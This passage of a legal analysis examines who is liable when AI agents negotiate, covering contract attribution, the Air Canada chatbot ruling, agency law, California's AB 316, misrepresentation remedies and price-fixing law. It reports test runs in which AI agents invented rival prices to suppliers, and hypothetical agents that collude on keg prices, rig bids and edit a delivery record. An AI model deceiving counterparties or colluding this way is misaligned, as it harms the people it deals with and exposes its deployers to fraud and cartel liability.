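The United Nations body for trade law has more detailed rules in its Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025), which has no force until a country enacts it. Article 7 lets the parties agree on how to attribute their systems' actions. (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, are drafting standard terms for companies that contract this way, but the European Law Institute had not approved them as of May.) Without an agreement, an action is attributed to the person who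 uses the system for that purpose. UNCITRAL's guide lists facts that help to identify that person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. All three point mainly to the wholesaler. An action can be attributed to the user even if they didn't know about the particular message, and an unexpected result doesn't by itself prevent attribution.

Under Article 8, which is optional, the other side can't rely on an agent's action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. If the wholesaler's agent offered a bar kegs of beer at $1.40 each when the usual price was $140, the bar would probably have to give up the bargain. The rule wouldn't help the wholesaler against the distiller, which had no reason to think that the message was a malfunction. After a year of published tests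 in which agents lied to suppliers, a deployer would also struggle to show that it could not have expected a lie.

UNCITRAL deliberately limited its rules to attribution. Its drafters considered a rule on the user's state of mind, possibly based on how the system was programmed and the circumstances in which somebody switched it on, but they dropped the idea and left the matter to judges. Under Article 10, however, a company that breaks a legal rule can't escape the consequences solely because it used an automated system.

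### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known decision about a company's own chatbot comes from Canada. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website while booking a flight after a grandmother's death. The chatbot suggested that passengers could apply for the airline's reduced bereavement fare retroactively, but employees later told Moffatt that this was not allowed. Moffatt claimed the fare difference of about C$880, according to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability regarding misinformation*.

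Air Canada had admitted that the chatbot used "misleading words", as Business Law Today recounts, but refused to pay. It argued that the correct information was elsewhere on its website and, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected both arguments in February 2024, finding that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for the information on it. Moffatt got C$650.88 in damages, or about C$812 with interest and fees.

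The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the ruling as an incremental step from older cases about pre-programmed tools. It is still a useful example of how the steps in the analysis fit together. The tribunal treated the chatbot's words as Air Canada's, then found that Air Canada itself had failed to take reasonable care that they were accurate. It did not have to decide whether a chatbot can be careless or whether anyone had been dishonest.

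Moffatt's claim was also easier than the distiller's would be. A passenger can reasonably expect an airline to be right about its own fares. The distiller would be hearing about a rival's price from a customer who wants a discount, so it would have more reason to be suspicious and may find it harder to show that the wholesaler owed it a duty of care.

### The agent as something like an employee

One attraction of agency law is that its rules already deal with people who use their own judgment and sometimes ignore orders. The legal scholar Matthew Scherer makes this point, and others have argued since the 1990s that a company that uses a computer as it would use a human agent should be subject to the same law.

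Suppose the wholesaler had a human buyer and told the buyer never to make a false statement to a supplier, but the buyer invented the rival quote anyway. Several rules in the Restatement might make the wholesaler answerable.

| Rule | What a court asks | The buyer who lied against orders |
|---|---|---|
| Actual authority | Did the buyer reasonably believe that the wholesaler wanted this? | Not the lie, though buying gin was within the buyer's authority |
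| Apparent authority | Did the wholesaler lead the distiller reasonably to believe that the buyer had authority? | Yes. The buyer used the wholesaler's name and email account, and the distiller never saw the instruction |
| Liability for employees | Did an employee commit a tort while doing assigned work? | Yes, if the lie meets the test for a tort. It was a forbidden way of doing the job |
| Liability for an agent's misrepresentations | Did an agent commit a tort while dealing with an outsider with apparent authority? | Yes, on the same condition, even if the buyer was not an employee |
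| The principal's own negligence | Was the wholesaler careless in choosing, training or supervising the buyer? | Perhaps. The instruction helps the wholesaler, and ignored complaints would hurt it |

Forbidding an act has never reliably protected an employer from liability when an employee does it anyway. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company*, an English case from 1862, a bus company had ordered its drivers not to race or obstruct rival buses. One driver pulled across the road in front of a rival bus and overturned it. The company had to pay because the driver was doing its work, however badly. If a private instruction were a defence, every employer would issue one to avoid liability.

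The analogy is harder to apply when the buyer is software. Actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believed, and it is unclear whether a language model believes anything in that sense. Apparent authority works better because it depends on what the wholesaler did and what the distiller believed. It also has a sensible limit, since a supplier could hardly believe that anyone had authorized an agent to order 500,000 cases of tonic water for a firm that normally buys 500. Article 8 of the UNCITRAL model law would probably lead to the same result, so choosing between the tool and agency approaches often doesn't affect whether there is a deal.

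The choice matters more for the lie. The rules on employees and on misrepresentations are forms of vicarious liability, which makes one person liable for a wrong that another person committed. Software can't commit a tort. Fraud also requires that somebody knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. A court could hold the wholesaler liable by analogy if a human with the same information would have committed fraud, but that would extend the law.

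The wholesaler's own conduct can remove this problem. Under the Restatement, a principal is also liable for a tort that it ratifies, meaning that it adopts the act afterwards. If a sales director reads the log, learns that the quote was invented and keeps buying at $18, a human being now knows about the lie and the wholesaler may well have ratified it.

An instruction not to lie therefore does very little to stop a court from attributing the message to the deployer. It matters more to whether the deployer took reasonable care. The instruction is evidence that the wholesaler tried to prevent lies, but also that it knew they might happen. The second point may be more damaging for a company that wrote the instruction and never opened a log afterwards.

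### Where agency law fits badly

Kolt uses agency law mainly to understand the problems that AI agents cause, and does not argue that courts should apply it to them directly. Agency law assumes that principals can keep agents in line through incentives, monitoring and enforcement, none of which transfers easily to software.

A company can pay a human negotiator a commission or threaten to withhold a bonus, but a language model has no use for either. Giving it a financial interest of its own would create the conflict between agent and principal that agency law tries to prevent. Kolt adds that human agents usually go wrong because of their motives, while AI agents often go wrong because they aren't competent. The vending machine tests fit this only partly. Opus 5.5 competently calculated a list of false prices to save money for the business it was running. It resembled an overzealous employee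 more than a disloyal or incompetent one, and courts have been most willing to hold employers liable for overzealous employees.

Monitoring is difficult because an agent can send messages faster than anyone can read them, and checking each one would remove much of the benefit of using it. A company can use a second AI system to monitor the first, but the second may have the same weaknesses. Human agents have a legal duty to tell the principal important facts they know, but researchers can't yet reliably determine what information an AI model has, let alone whether its reports match that information.

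A deployer can switch off an agent that breaks the rules, although this may be expensive if the business depends on it. Nobody can fine the agent or send it to prison, and it has no career to lose. Some models do seem to take penalties into account. For example, Opus 4.8's output included the question of whether it would be reported for collusion. But this is a weak substitute for deterrence, because nobody can actually punish the model.

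The most serious objection is that a principal's liability for an agent's torts often depends on how much control the principal has over the agent's work. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who argues that applying this test to AI would reward companies for failing to control their software. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman likewise thinks that agency law stops being useful just when an AI system becomes hard to control. The victim of a human contractor can at least sue the contractor, but nobody can sue an AI agent, so if its deployer escapes liability because it had too little control, the victim may have to try suing the developer or bear the loss.

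Kolt would therefore look at who was best able to prevent the harm and who has the resources to put it right. It would matter, for example, who had seen the safety tests and who could change how the agent worked. This approach seems more promising than asking how independent the agent was, although it could lead a court to hold the developer liable as easily as the wholesaler. Kolt also finds the Restatement's rule on negligent selection and supervision helpful, but doubts whether its limit to foreseeable harm suits software whose behavior is hard to predict.

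Under the Restatement, an agent with special skills has to meet a higher standard of care. If the same rule applied to software, an agent built for negotiation would have to meet a higher standard than a general-purpose one. Kolt worries that well-funded developers might then stop making specialized agents to avoid the extra liability, and leave the market to companies that make worse ones.

### What California's AB 316 changes

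The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants from making an argument like Air Canada's. Since January 1, 2026, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI can't argue in their defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" to the plaintiff. According to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis, the California Federation of Labor Unions supported the bill, while the industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it.

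The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". AB 316 doesn't create a new right to sue or make deployers liable without fault where they weren't already. The distiller would still have to prove every part of its claim. Depending on the claim, this could include showing that it relied on the false quote and lost money as a result, and that the wholesaler was careless or dishonest. Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, which now contains the rule, the wholesaler can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and argue that somebody else, such as the developer, was at fault.

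The exception for foreseeability may matter a great deal. A deployer can't argue that the agent acted on its own, but it can argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do, and it may use much the same evidence. The strength of that argument could depend on which model the deployer used and when. Andon Labs had not seen a GPT model lie to suppliers before it tested GPT-6 Sol in September 2026, so a company that used an earlier version had a better case for being surprised than one that used a Claude model with a published record of inventing quotes.

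AB 316 also doesn't remove the need to prove the defendant's state of mind. If a fraud claim requires knowledge, the wholesaler can still reply that nobody there knew about the lie. It would be arguing that the distiller has failed to prove part of its case, as any defendant may, rather than blaming the AI for the harm.

The Federal Register text of President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), contains no rule treating AI agents as tools, though some reports have described the order that way. The closest provision is section 4, which directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, including by "employing AI agents". This wording puts the blame on the person who uses the agent, much as the Ninth Circuit did in Amazon's case against Perplexity. But the section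 sets priorities for enforcing existing criminal law, and does not establish who has to compensate a distiller or what happens when an agent breaks a rule that nobody asked it to break.

### English law on vicarious liability

The most detailed English guidance is a statement of about 130 pages that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published on July 7, 2026. The taskforce has the support of the Ministry of Justice, and its chair is Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of the country's most senior judges, as Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026) explains. The statement isn't binding, but Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, notes that courts have often cited the taskforce's earlier ones. (Whittaker was a member of the expert group that supported the drafting.)

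The taskforce's view is that nobody can be vicariously liable for what an AI agent does. As Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* sets out, one party can be vicariously liable only for a wrong committed by another legal person, and an AI system is not a legal person. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who misuses an AI agent. If the wholesaler's sales director carelessly ignored complaints about the agent, the distiller could try to hold the wholesaler liable for the director's carelessness.

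The company may also be liable for the statement itself. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, the taskforce thinks a business can be responsible for a chatbot's false statements if it held the chatbot out as communicating on its behalf. A company that gives an agent its name and an email account and sends it to negotiate has probably done that. To decide whether the business was negligent, a court should look at what people did when they designed, tested and deployed the system. The Canadian tribunal took a similar approach to Air Canada.

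Deceit is harder to prove. The taskforce suggests that a company is liable for deceit by an AI system only if the company knew enough about the kind of statement the system would make and intended others to act on it, or was reckless about whether the statement was true. A wholesaler that had seen its agent invent quotes before and left it running might be reckless. A wholesaler with no reason to suspect its agent probably wouldn't be, even if the log clearly recorded the agent's plan. What a company knows through its software also affects whether the other side can undo the contract.

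The statement covers harm that nobody intended. The invented gin quote can fall within it, because no person at the wholesaler meant to deceive anyone. If the sales director had ordered the lie, the statement would not cover it, but it would be an ordinary case of deceit.

The exclusions cover much of what happens when agents compete. The taskforce did not consider how AI systems form contracts, or competition claims such as one over the agreement on keg prices. It also left out the economic torts, a group of civil wrongs that includes conspiracy and harming a business by unlawful means. A rival that lost the hotel chain's tender because the wholesaler's agent had edited a delivery record might well want to sue for one of these torts.

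## Can the other side undo a deal won by an agent's lie?

The other side can usually undo the deal if it discovers the lie while the deal can still be reversed. Contract law lets a party cancel a deal it made because of a false statement, often even if nobody meant to deceive it. Compensation is harder to get. Fraud claims allow the most compensation, but they require a dishonest speaker, and when an AI agent lies on its own initiative, there may be no dishonest person.

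### A false price for soda

Early in one of the September vending machine runs, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier had refused its request for a lower price. It then emailed a competing supplier a list of what "my current supplier charges me", with sodas at $1.00. Andon Labs explains that the listed prices were the discounted ones the agent had failed to get. The new supplier matched them.

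Suppose the new supplier was a real company and the agent ordered 1,000 cans. (The order size is invented, but the prices come from the log.) The new supplier receives $1,000 for cans that would have cost the buyer $1,350 from its old supplier. A month later, the new supplier learns that the agent lied and wants either its cans back or more money.

A court would probably treat the email as the deployer's own statement, since the agent had at least apparent authority to write it. In California, AB 316 would also stop the deployer from arguing that the agent had acted autonomously. The supplier still has to show that the law gives a remedy for this kind of false statement about price.

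### Fraudulent, negligent and innocent misrepresentation

The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, also from the American Law Institute, is the usual summary of the American rules. Section 159 defines a misrepresentation as an assertion that is "not in accord with the facts", whatever the speaker believed. Hiding a fact can count as an assertion under section 160, and silence can under section 161, for example when a party learns before the deal closes that something it said earlier was false.

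Under section 162, a misrepresentation is fraudulent if the speaker intends it to win the other side's agreement and knows that it is false, or knows that there is no basis for it. It is material if it would be likely to persuade a reasonable person to agree. Section 164 lets the deceived party cancel the contract if the misrepresentation was either fraudulent or material, as long as it led that party to agree and the party was justified in relying on it. (Section 163 covers a rarer case, where the lie concerns what the contract is or its essential terms, and there may be no contract at all.)

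The supplier therefore doesn't need to prove that anyone knew the soda price was false. It can show instead that the false price was material, which is easy because the supplier matched that price to the cent.

English law also allows rescission without proof of dishonesty. Rescission undoes the contract, and each side gives back what it received. In both countries, damages depend on the speaker's state of mind.

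| Kind of misrepresentation | The speaker's state of mind | United States | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | Knew it was false, or did not care whether it was true | Rescission; damages, sometimes with a punitive element | Rescission; damages for deceit |
| Negligent | Believed it, but without taking reasonable care | Rescission if material; damages in some cases, often only if the speaker owed a special duty | Rescission; damages under the Misrepresentation Act 1967 |
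| Innocent | Believed it, with good reason | Rescission if material; damages only rarely | Rescission, or damages instead if the court prefers |

Under section 2(1) of the 1967 Act, a party that entered a contract because of the other side's misrepresentation can recover damages as if there had been fraud, unless the other side proves that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement and did believe it. If nobody at the buyer's company saw the AI agent's email, nobody there believed it. The company may therefore be unable to prove this defense, even though the lack of a human mind would protect it against a claim for deceit.

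That argument has not yet been properly tested. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that no English authority decides whether an AI system can make a statement "on behalf" of a legal person. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's focus on human carelessness would also make it easier for a careful deployer to avoid liability than the wording of the Act seems to.

The kind of misrepresentation also decides who can be sued. *Reid Torr v Brendan Connor* (2024), from the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, concerned a Ferrari that had been in a crash. Torr won a misrepresentation claim against a company, but it went into liquidation on the day of the judgment and he recovered nothing. He then sued Connor personally, but only for fraud, because only the company could be liable for innocent or negligent misrepresentation. If an AI agent lied to a supplier while trading for a company with no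 money, the supplier could also recover nothing, because there might be no person to sue for fraud.

### Where bluffing ends

Suppliers expect buyers to exaggerate, and courts have long refused to punish some false statements made in bargaining. In *Vernon v Keys*, an English case from 1810, a buyer falsely told the seller that his partners would not pay more than a certain sum, and the seller got no remedy. Massachusetts courts in the nineteenth century excused sellers who lied about what they had paid for a property, because they thought a sensible buyer would ignore such claims.

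Courts have treated lies about rival offers differently. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corp.* (1952), a landlord falsely told a tenant that somebody else had offered a higher rent, and the tenant agreed to pay it. Massachusetts's highest court held that the tenant could sue for deceit. An Oklahoma appeals court took a similar view in *Beavers v. Lamplighters Realty* (1976), where a real estate agent had made up a competing buyer for a house.

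A negotiator's own limit is partly a matter of intention and can change during the conversation, whereas a rival's offer is an outside event that either happened or didn't, and the other side usually can't check. The distiller's claim over the invented $18 gin quote is therefore close to *Kabatchnick*. The soda lie is a slightly harder case because it was about a price already paid, and the old Massachusetts cases give the deployer an argument. But a modern court would probably treat the two lies alike, because each gave the supplier a false price to match.

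The agent could lawfully have written that it wanted to pay $1.00, or that it would go no higher. Vague wording would have been riskier. Legal Guide's *Bisset v Wilkinson & Anor* quotes the English judge Lord Justice Bowen, who called it a fallacy that an opinion can never involve a statement of fact. An opinion adds little when both sides know the facts equally well, but when only one side knows them, its opinion may imply that it has facts to support it. An agent that was paying $1.35 and wrote that "about a dollar is normal for us" would not be safe just because it had avoided an exact figure.

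### What the supplier would get

If the supplier rescinds, it refunds the $1,000 and takes back the cans. That works while the cans are in a warehouse. But suppose they have gone into a vending machine, and customers have bought 600 of them by the time the supplier finds out. Those customers did nothing wrong, and the supplier can't demand the cans from them.

Legal Guide's *Misrep Remedies* includes an English judgment that shows a similar limit. Caldwell, who had sold a car to a swindler, could have ended the contract by finding the car and taking it back, but only before an innocent person bought it. In the supplier's case, a court may be able to order the buyer to pay for the 600 missing cans instead of returning them, but it would have to decide what they were worth. The supplier also has to choose reasonably quickly. If it keeps delivering at $1.00 after learning of the lie, it may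 lose the right to rescind.

Rescission is worth more when most of the contract has yet to be performed. A distiller that discovers the false quote in the second month of a one-year gin supply contract can refuse to deliver the rest at $18 a case and renegotiate.

If the supplier claims damages for fraud, American courts generally use one of two measures. The first is the difference between the value of what the supplier gave and what it received. If the cans were worth $1.20 each on the wholesale market, the supplier lost $200. The second, the benefit of the bargain, puts the victim where it would have been if the statement had been true. This often awards more, but here it gives the supplier nothing, because it would still have sold its cans for $1.00 if the buyer really had been paying $1.00.

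English courts ask where the supplier would be without the lie, which means working out what it would have charged rather than using the $1.35 on the old supplier's invoice. A new supplier that knew the true price might have quoted $1.30 to win the business, for a loss of $300, or $1.15, for a loss of $150. It might even have offered $1.00 to attract a new customer, in which case it lost nothing. The supplier's own staff may not know which price they would have quoted, and by the time of the trial they have a reason to name the highest.

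English law makes it easier to prove that a deliberate lie had some effect. New Law Journal's *Misrepresentation* (2007) summarizes *Ross River v Cambridge City Football Club*, in which the High Court said that when an experienced party deliberately lies to influence a negotiation, there is a "most powerful inference" that the lie worked. This inference does not establish the size of the effect.

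In *Clef Aquitaine v Laporte* (2000), the English Court of Appeal accepted that a deceived party that made a profit could still recover the difference between its deal and the better one it would have negotiated. The party has to prove that the better deal was available.

### Can software be deceived?

A lie normally has to influence somebody before the other side can undo the deal. If the new supplier is also using an agent, no human there may ever have read the false price.

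An English judge dealt with a simpler version of this problem in 2007. Renault UK gave discounts to members of a pilots' association, and a company called FleetPro placed 217 orders under the scheme in ten months, only three of them for people who qualified. FleetPro's sole director emailed each order with the scheme's code, and an assistant at Renault entered it into a computer, which applied the discount. According to Out-Law News' *Telling lies to a computer is still lying, rules High Court*, Judge Richard Seymour saw no objection in principle to finding that a fraudulent misrepresentation had been made to a machine. He considered it enough that Renault had set up the machine to handle an order differently when it received the false information.

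That test works for a pricing program with a rule such as "match any competitor down to 95 cents". It is harder to apply to a language model, which may have given the discount for some other reason. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes a study of AI shopping agents in which some paid more than the retail price even when they "knew" what it was. If the supplier's agent negotiated just as badly, it might have accepted $1.00 without any lie.

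It is easier to test what an AI agent would have done without the lie than what a human salesperson would have done, because the agent can be run again with no memory of it. An expert could rerun the supplier's agent with $1.35 in the email in place of $1.00. If it quoted an average of $1.27 over 100 runs, that would be some evidence that the lie cost the supplier 27 cents a can. The evidence would be weaker if the developer had since replaced the model, or if the result depended on how the buyer's agent would have replied. It would still be better than most of the evidence courts have when they ask what somebody would have done.

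The supplier's agent might also have suspected the lie and matched the price anyway. Judge Seymour endorsed a 1914 ruling that a deceiver can't escape liability because the victim's agent knew the truth. The ruling concerned human agents, but there is little reason to give the liar a better defense when the agent is software. (If the buyer's agent had slipped hidden instructions into its email, it would have been tampering with the supplier's software, which raises different issues.)

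Renault won its argument about the machine but lost the case, because it had made a profit on every car and couldn't show that it would have sold them at full price. As the law professor Andrew Tettenborn pointed out, the judge also held that he had no power to make FleetPro hand over its profits, because FleetPro had no duty of loyalty to Renault, so FleetPro kept them. American courts are more willing to make wrongdoers give up their profits, a remedy called disgorgement, but mainly when the wrongdoers knew what they were doing.

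### Quoine v B2C2

FleetPro's director lied to a machine. When a machine produces the lie, a court hearing a fraud claim needs a way to decide what the deployer knew. The most important guidance comes from the Singapore Court of Appeal's decision in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), which involved a mistake rather than a lie.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and did about 98% of the market-making on it, posting orders to buy and sell so that other traders always had somebody to deal with. On April 13, 2017, it changed some passwords and forgot to update the program that posted these orders. The program could no longer get prices from elsewhere, so it stopped posting. Over the next six days, other traders used up most of the remaining orders.

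B2C2, a trading firm, also used software to post orders on the exchange. The software normally based its prices on the best orders there. One of B2C2's directors, Maxime Boonen, had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether (another cryptocurrency) so that it could keep running if there weren't enough orders. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

On April 19 the shortage of orders set off a second automatic process. Two customers had borrowed ether, and the exchange's system wrongly flagged them as possibly unable to repay it. The system closed their positions by buying ether at the best price available, which by then was B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold 309 ether for roughly 3,092 bitcoin, about 250 times the market rate. No human had approved the trades. Quoine canceled them the next day, and B2C2 sued, pointing out that Quoine's terms described a filled order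 as irreversible.

Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because the customers were mistaken about the price and B2C2 knew it. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knows this. If the other side ought to have known but didn't, a court can set the contract aside only if that side behaved unconscionably.

Four of the five judges rejected the defense. They held that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the trades, and that B2C2 lacked the necessary knowledge. B2C2's software was deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input, so the judges looked at the state of mind of its programmer, Boonen. They asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he had meant to exploit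 that. He had chosen the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and he had thought such trades unlikely.

The majority also considered what Boonen knew between finishing the programming and the trades. If he or whoever was running the software had learned of the mistake before the trades and let the software keep running to profit from it, that knowledge would have counted. But Boonen didn't know about the fault until the following morning, when he sent Quoine an email with the subject "Major Quoine database breakdown".

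Jonathan Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, dissented and would have allowed Quoine to undo the trades. He thought the majority's test required a programmer to have "prophetic foresight" of a particular error, or to know in advance that every trade at a given price would be an error. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have understood if told what had happened. Any such trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, as Boonen did.

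The majority called it artificial to imagine humans reviewing a trade when both sides had agreed to let software make it without review. Exchanges also have a practical reason to want certainty, since B2C2's software had already sold nearly a third of the bitcoin on other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. Mance answered that a court could refuse to undo a trade if doing so would hurt an innocent third party.

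The supplier in the soda example would have a weak claim under the law of mistake, because it knew it was selling at $1.00 and was wrong only about a rival's price, which was not a term of the contract. The judges in *Quoine* cited cases in which a party could enforce a deal despite keeping quiet about the other side's error. They also quoted a nineteenth-century judge who made an exception for fraud or deceit. The supplier still has a claim because the agent made a false statement.

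### When the agent chooses its own tactics

It made sense to ask Boonen why he chose the price of 10 bitcoin, because he typed it in himself. The false soda price was written by the model. Anthropic's engineers trained the model but had never heard of the supplier, and whoever wrote the agent's instructions wanted a high bank balance and didn't mention lying. A court that asked what these people knew about the email when they did their work would find that they knew nothing, even though the true price was in the model's context window when it wrote the false one.

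The trial judge in *Quoine* limited his test to deterministic programs and expected the law to develop for computers that could be said to have a mind of their own. *Explainable machine learning*, an article from SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, also questions whether courts should look to the programmer's knowledge when a system has learned its behavior from data. It quotes a 2018 remark by the UK Supreme Court that judges who can identify the "governing mind" of a corporation will no doubt be able to do the same for robots, though no British court had yet had to.

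The majority's rule about later knowledge fits AI agents better. If a manager reads the log on Monday, sees the invented price and lets the agent sign on Tuesday, the manager knew about the lie before the contract existed. The rule doesn't cover a manager who never looks, unless the manager was deliberately avoiding the truth, which the judges treated as actual knowledge.

The soda email would easily count as a lie under Mance's approach, because an honest person who saw it together with the $1.35 price would know it was false. But Mance only wanted to use his test to undo a contract, and the supplier can already do that by proving an innocent misrepresentation. A court that used the test to award damages for fraud would be calling a company dishonest because of what an imaginary person would have known.

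Matthew Oliver, whom Gilbert + Tobin quote, would avoid asking what software believes. He argues that a person who sets up an AI program to make contracts is offering to deal on whatever terms the program proposes. His argument explains why the soda deal is binding in the first place, but it doesn't help a supplier who has to prove that somebody lied.

### Deceit by AI in English law

*When chatbots mislead* (Young, 2026) argues that misrepresentation law depends on human intention and agency, and that autonomous AI challenges both. This is truer of deceit than of rescission. In the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view, deceit still requires a guilty human or company. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the Taskforce as saying that the developer or user must have "intended that the AI should produce the false output", or been reckless about its truth. The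 developer or user must also have intended somebody to believe the statement.

A deployer that sends an agent to negotiate by email wants suppliers to believe the emails, so the dispute would be about the false price. Because the soda buyer's deployer didn't intend the false price, the supplier would have to prove recklessness. In the English tort of deceit, recklessness means not caring whether a statement is true. Since *Derry v Peek* (1889), even gross carelessness has not been enough if the speaker honestly believed the statement.

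It is unclear how that applies to a company that has no belief about whether its agent's statement is true. Slaughter and May describe deceit as a false statement made without belief in its truth. Taken literally, this could cover every false message an unsupervised agent sends, because nobody at the company has seen it and so nobody believes it. The taskforce avoids that result by also requiring the company to know enough about the kind of statement the agent would make. That seems sensible, since otherwise an honest company could commit fraud whenever its agent got a figure wrong.

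The requirement is hard to apply when the deployer knew that its model sometimes invents prices for suppliers, but not that it would do so on this occasion. Suppose the deployer had read Andon Labs' September report, chose Opus 5.5 anyway and told it only to get the lowest price. A court might call that indifference to the truth. If the deployer had also told the agent not to lie and checked a sample of its emails, the supplier would probably be limited to rescission or a claim under the 1967 Act.

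Labeling the emails as AI-generated might help the deployer a little. Slaughter and May report the taskforce's view that a person who merely passes on AI output, labeled as AI output, without knowing or believing anything about it, probably isn't responsible for its accuracy. But a company whose agent writes "my current supplier charges me" is using the statement to get a lower price, and a label is unlikely to change that.

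## If agents agree on prices or bids with each other, have their deployers agreed?

Courts would probably treat the deployers as having agreed, both under European Union law and in an American civil case, although no court seems to have decided a case in which no person knew about the agreement. American prosecutors would find it harder, because they would have to prove that someone intended to fix prices.

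In the beer deal, the wholesaler's agent and two competitors' agents agreed by message to charge at least $140 a keg. Nobody lied to the bars that overpaid, so they have no claim for misrepresentation. If three sales directors had exchanged the same messages, their companies would plainly have formed a cartel. But no sales director knew about the messages, and each company will argue that it never agreed to anything.

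### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, whether or not they are in writing. American courts look for a meeting of minds or, in the Supreme Court's 1984 phrase, "a conscious commitment to a common scheme".

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also covers "concerted practices", which are looser than agreements. The EU's Court of Justice requires each firm to decide its commercial policy independently. It bars direct or indirect contact between firms that distorts normal competition, if the contact influences a rival's conduct or reveals a firm's own plans to a rival, or is meant to. According to the judgment reproduced in EU Law Radar's *Case C-74/14, Eturas*, a concerted practice consists of such contact, later conduct on the market and a causal link between the two.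 The court presumes the link if the firm stays in the market, since a firm that has learned its rivals' plans will normally take them into account.

An agent that emails its company's July prices to a rival can expose both companies to liability in Europe, even if the rival never replies. In the United States, a message that nobody accepts is not yet an agreement under Section 1 of the Sherman Act.

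Price fixing and bid rigging are illegal in both systems even without proof that prices rose. American lawyers call this the per se rule, and EU lawyers call such an agreement a restriction "by object". These agreements nearly always raise prices when they work and hardly ever bring a benefit that the firms couldn't get in another way, so a trial about their effects would cost a lot and rarely change the result. American courts also won't consider whether the agreed price was reasonable, because judges would then have to decide what a reasonable price is. The keg deal would have been illegal even if a fourth wholesaler had undercut all three and no bar had paid $140.

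EU law leaves a little more room for argument. In *Algorithmic competition* (2023), the EU's note to the OECD, the Commission accepts that it must consider any efficiencies firms can demonstrate, though a plain price cartel is very unlikely to have any.

### A rigged bid

In bid rigging, suppliers decide among themselves who will win a contract, and the others deliberately bid too high. In December 2025 Brett Sanborn, the president of a North Carolina construction company, pleaded guilty to rigging bids on contracts for American military bases. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Global Cartel Law Quarterly* (2026), the conspirators agreed who would bid lowest and who would submit the losing "comp" bids.

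Suppose a hospital group buys 1,000 units of a product in each of five tenders and will pay no more than $100 a unit. Three suppliers use agents to bid, and their costs are $80, $90 and $95 a unit. If the agents compete, the $80 supplier wins every time by bidding just under $90, because the $90 supplier can't match that without losing money.

The agents then agree to take turns winning at $100. An equal rotation would leave the $80 supplier worse off, because it would earn $20 a unit on a third of the contracts instead of about $10 a unit on all of them. So its agent holds out for three contracts out of five. For each contract, the chosen winner bids $100 and the other two bid $103 and $106.

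| Supplier's cost | Profit if they compete | Contracts under the pact | Profit under the pact |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | About $50,000 | 3 | $60,000 |
| $90 | $0 | 1 | $10,000 |
| $95 | $0 | 1 | $5,000 |

The hospital group pays about $10 too much on each of 5,000 units, an overcharge of $50,000. The suppliers gain only $25,000 between them. The other $25,000 is wasted, because under the pact the work sometimes goes to a supplier with higher costs.

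American law lets the buyer recover three times the overcharge ($150,000 here), plus its lawyers' fees. Each supplier is liable for the whole amount and can't make the others contribute. If the $95 supplier is the only one with any money, it may have to pay $150,000 for a pact that earned it $5,000. Most cartels try to stay hidden, which helps justify the multiplier. If damages were the only risk, this cartel would still be profitable on average for the group if the chance of having to pay them was below one in six.

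Under federal law, generally only direct buyers can claim these damages. A bar that bought kegs from the wholesaler could sue, but a drinker who paid more for a pint could not. Many states allow indirect buyers to sue under state law. In the EU, both the bar and the drinker could claim, but only for their actual loss. The authorities can also act on their own. A Sherman Act conviction carries a fine of up to $100 million for a company and up to ten years in prison for an individual.

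### The poster cartels

The best-known cartels to use pricing software sold posters on Amazon. David Topkins, an executive at an American online seller, agreed with competitors on prices for certain posters, then wrote code that made his company's pricing software follow the agreement. In *United States v. Topkins* (2015), he pleaded guilty and agreed to pay a $20,000 fine.

Two British sellers, Trod and GB eye, agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon's UK site and used repricing software to carry out the agreement. In 2016 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, fined Trod £163,371. GB eye, which had reported the cartel, paid no fine. Trod's managing director, Daniel Aston, accepted a five-year ban from acting as a company director.

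Hogan Lovells' *DOJ Antitrust official lays out criminal enforcement playbook for algorithmic pricing cases* states that the Justice Department has not yet brought a criminal case involving an algorithmic pricing tool. That is hard to reconcile with *Topkins*, unless the firm meant only the newer systems that several competitors share.

Neither poster case was legally difficult. People had made the agreement before any software carried it out, so the authorities could prove the cartel without showing how the program worked. In its note to the OECD, the Commission treats such cases as a separate category that raises no special problems. It distinguishes them from cases where self-learning algorithms arrive at similar prices without any communication between humans.

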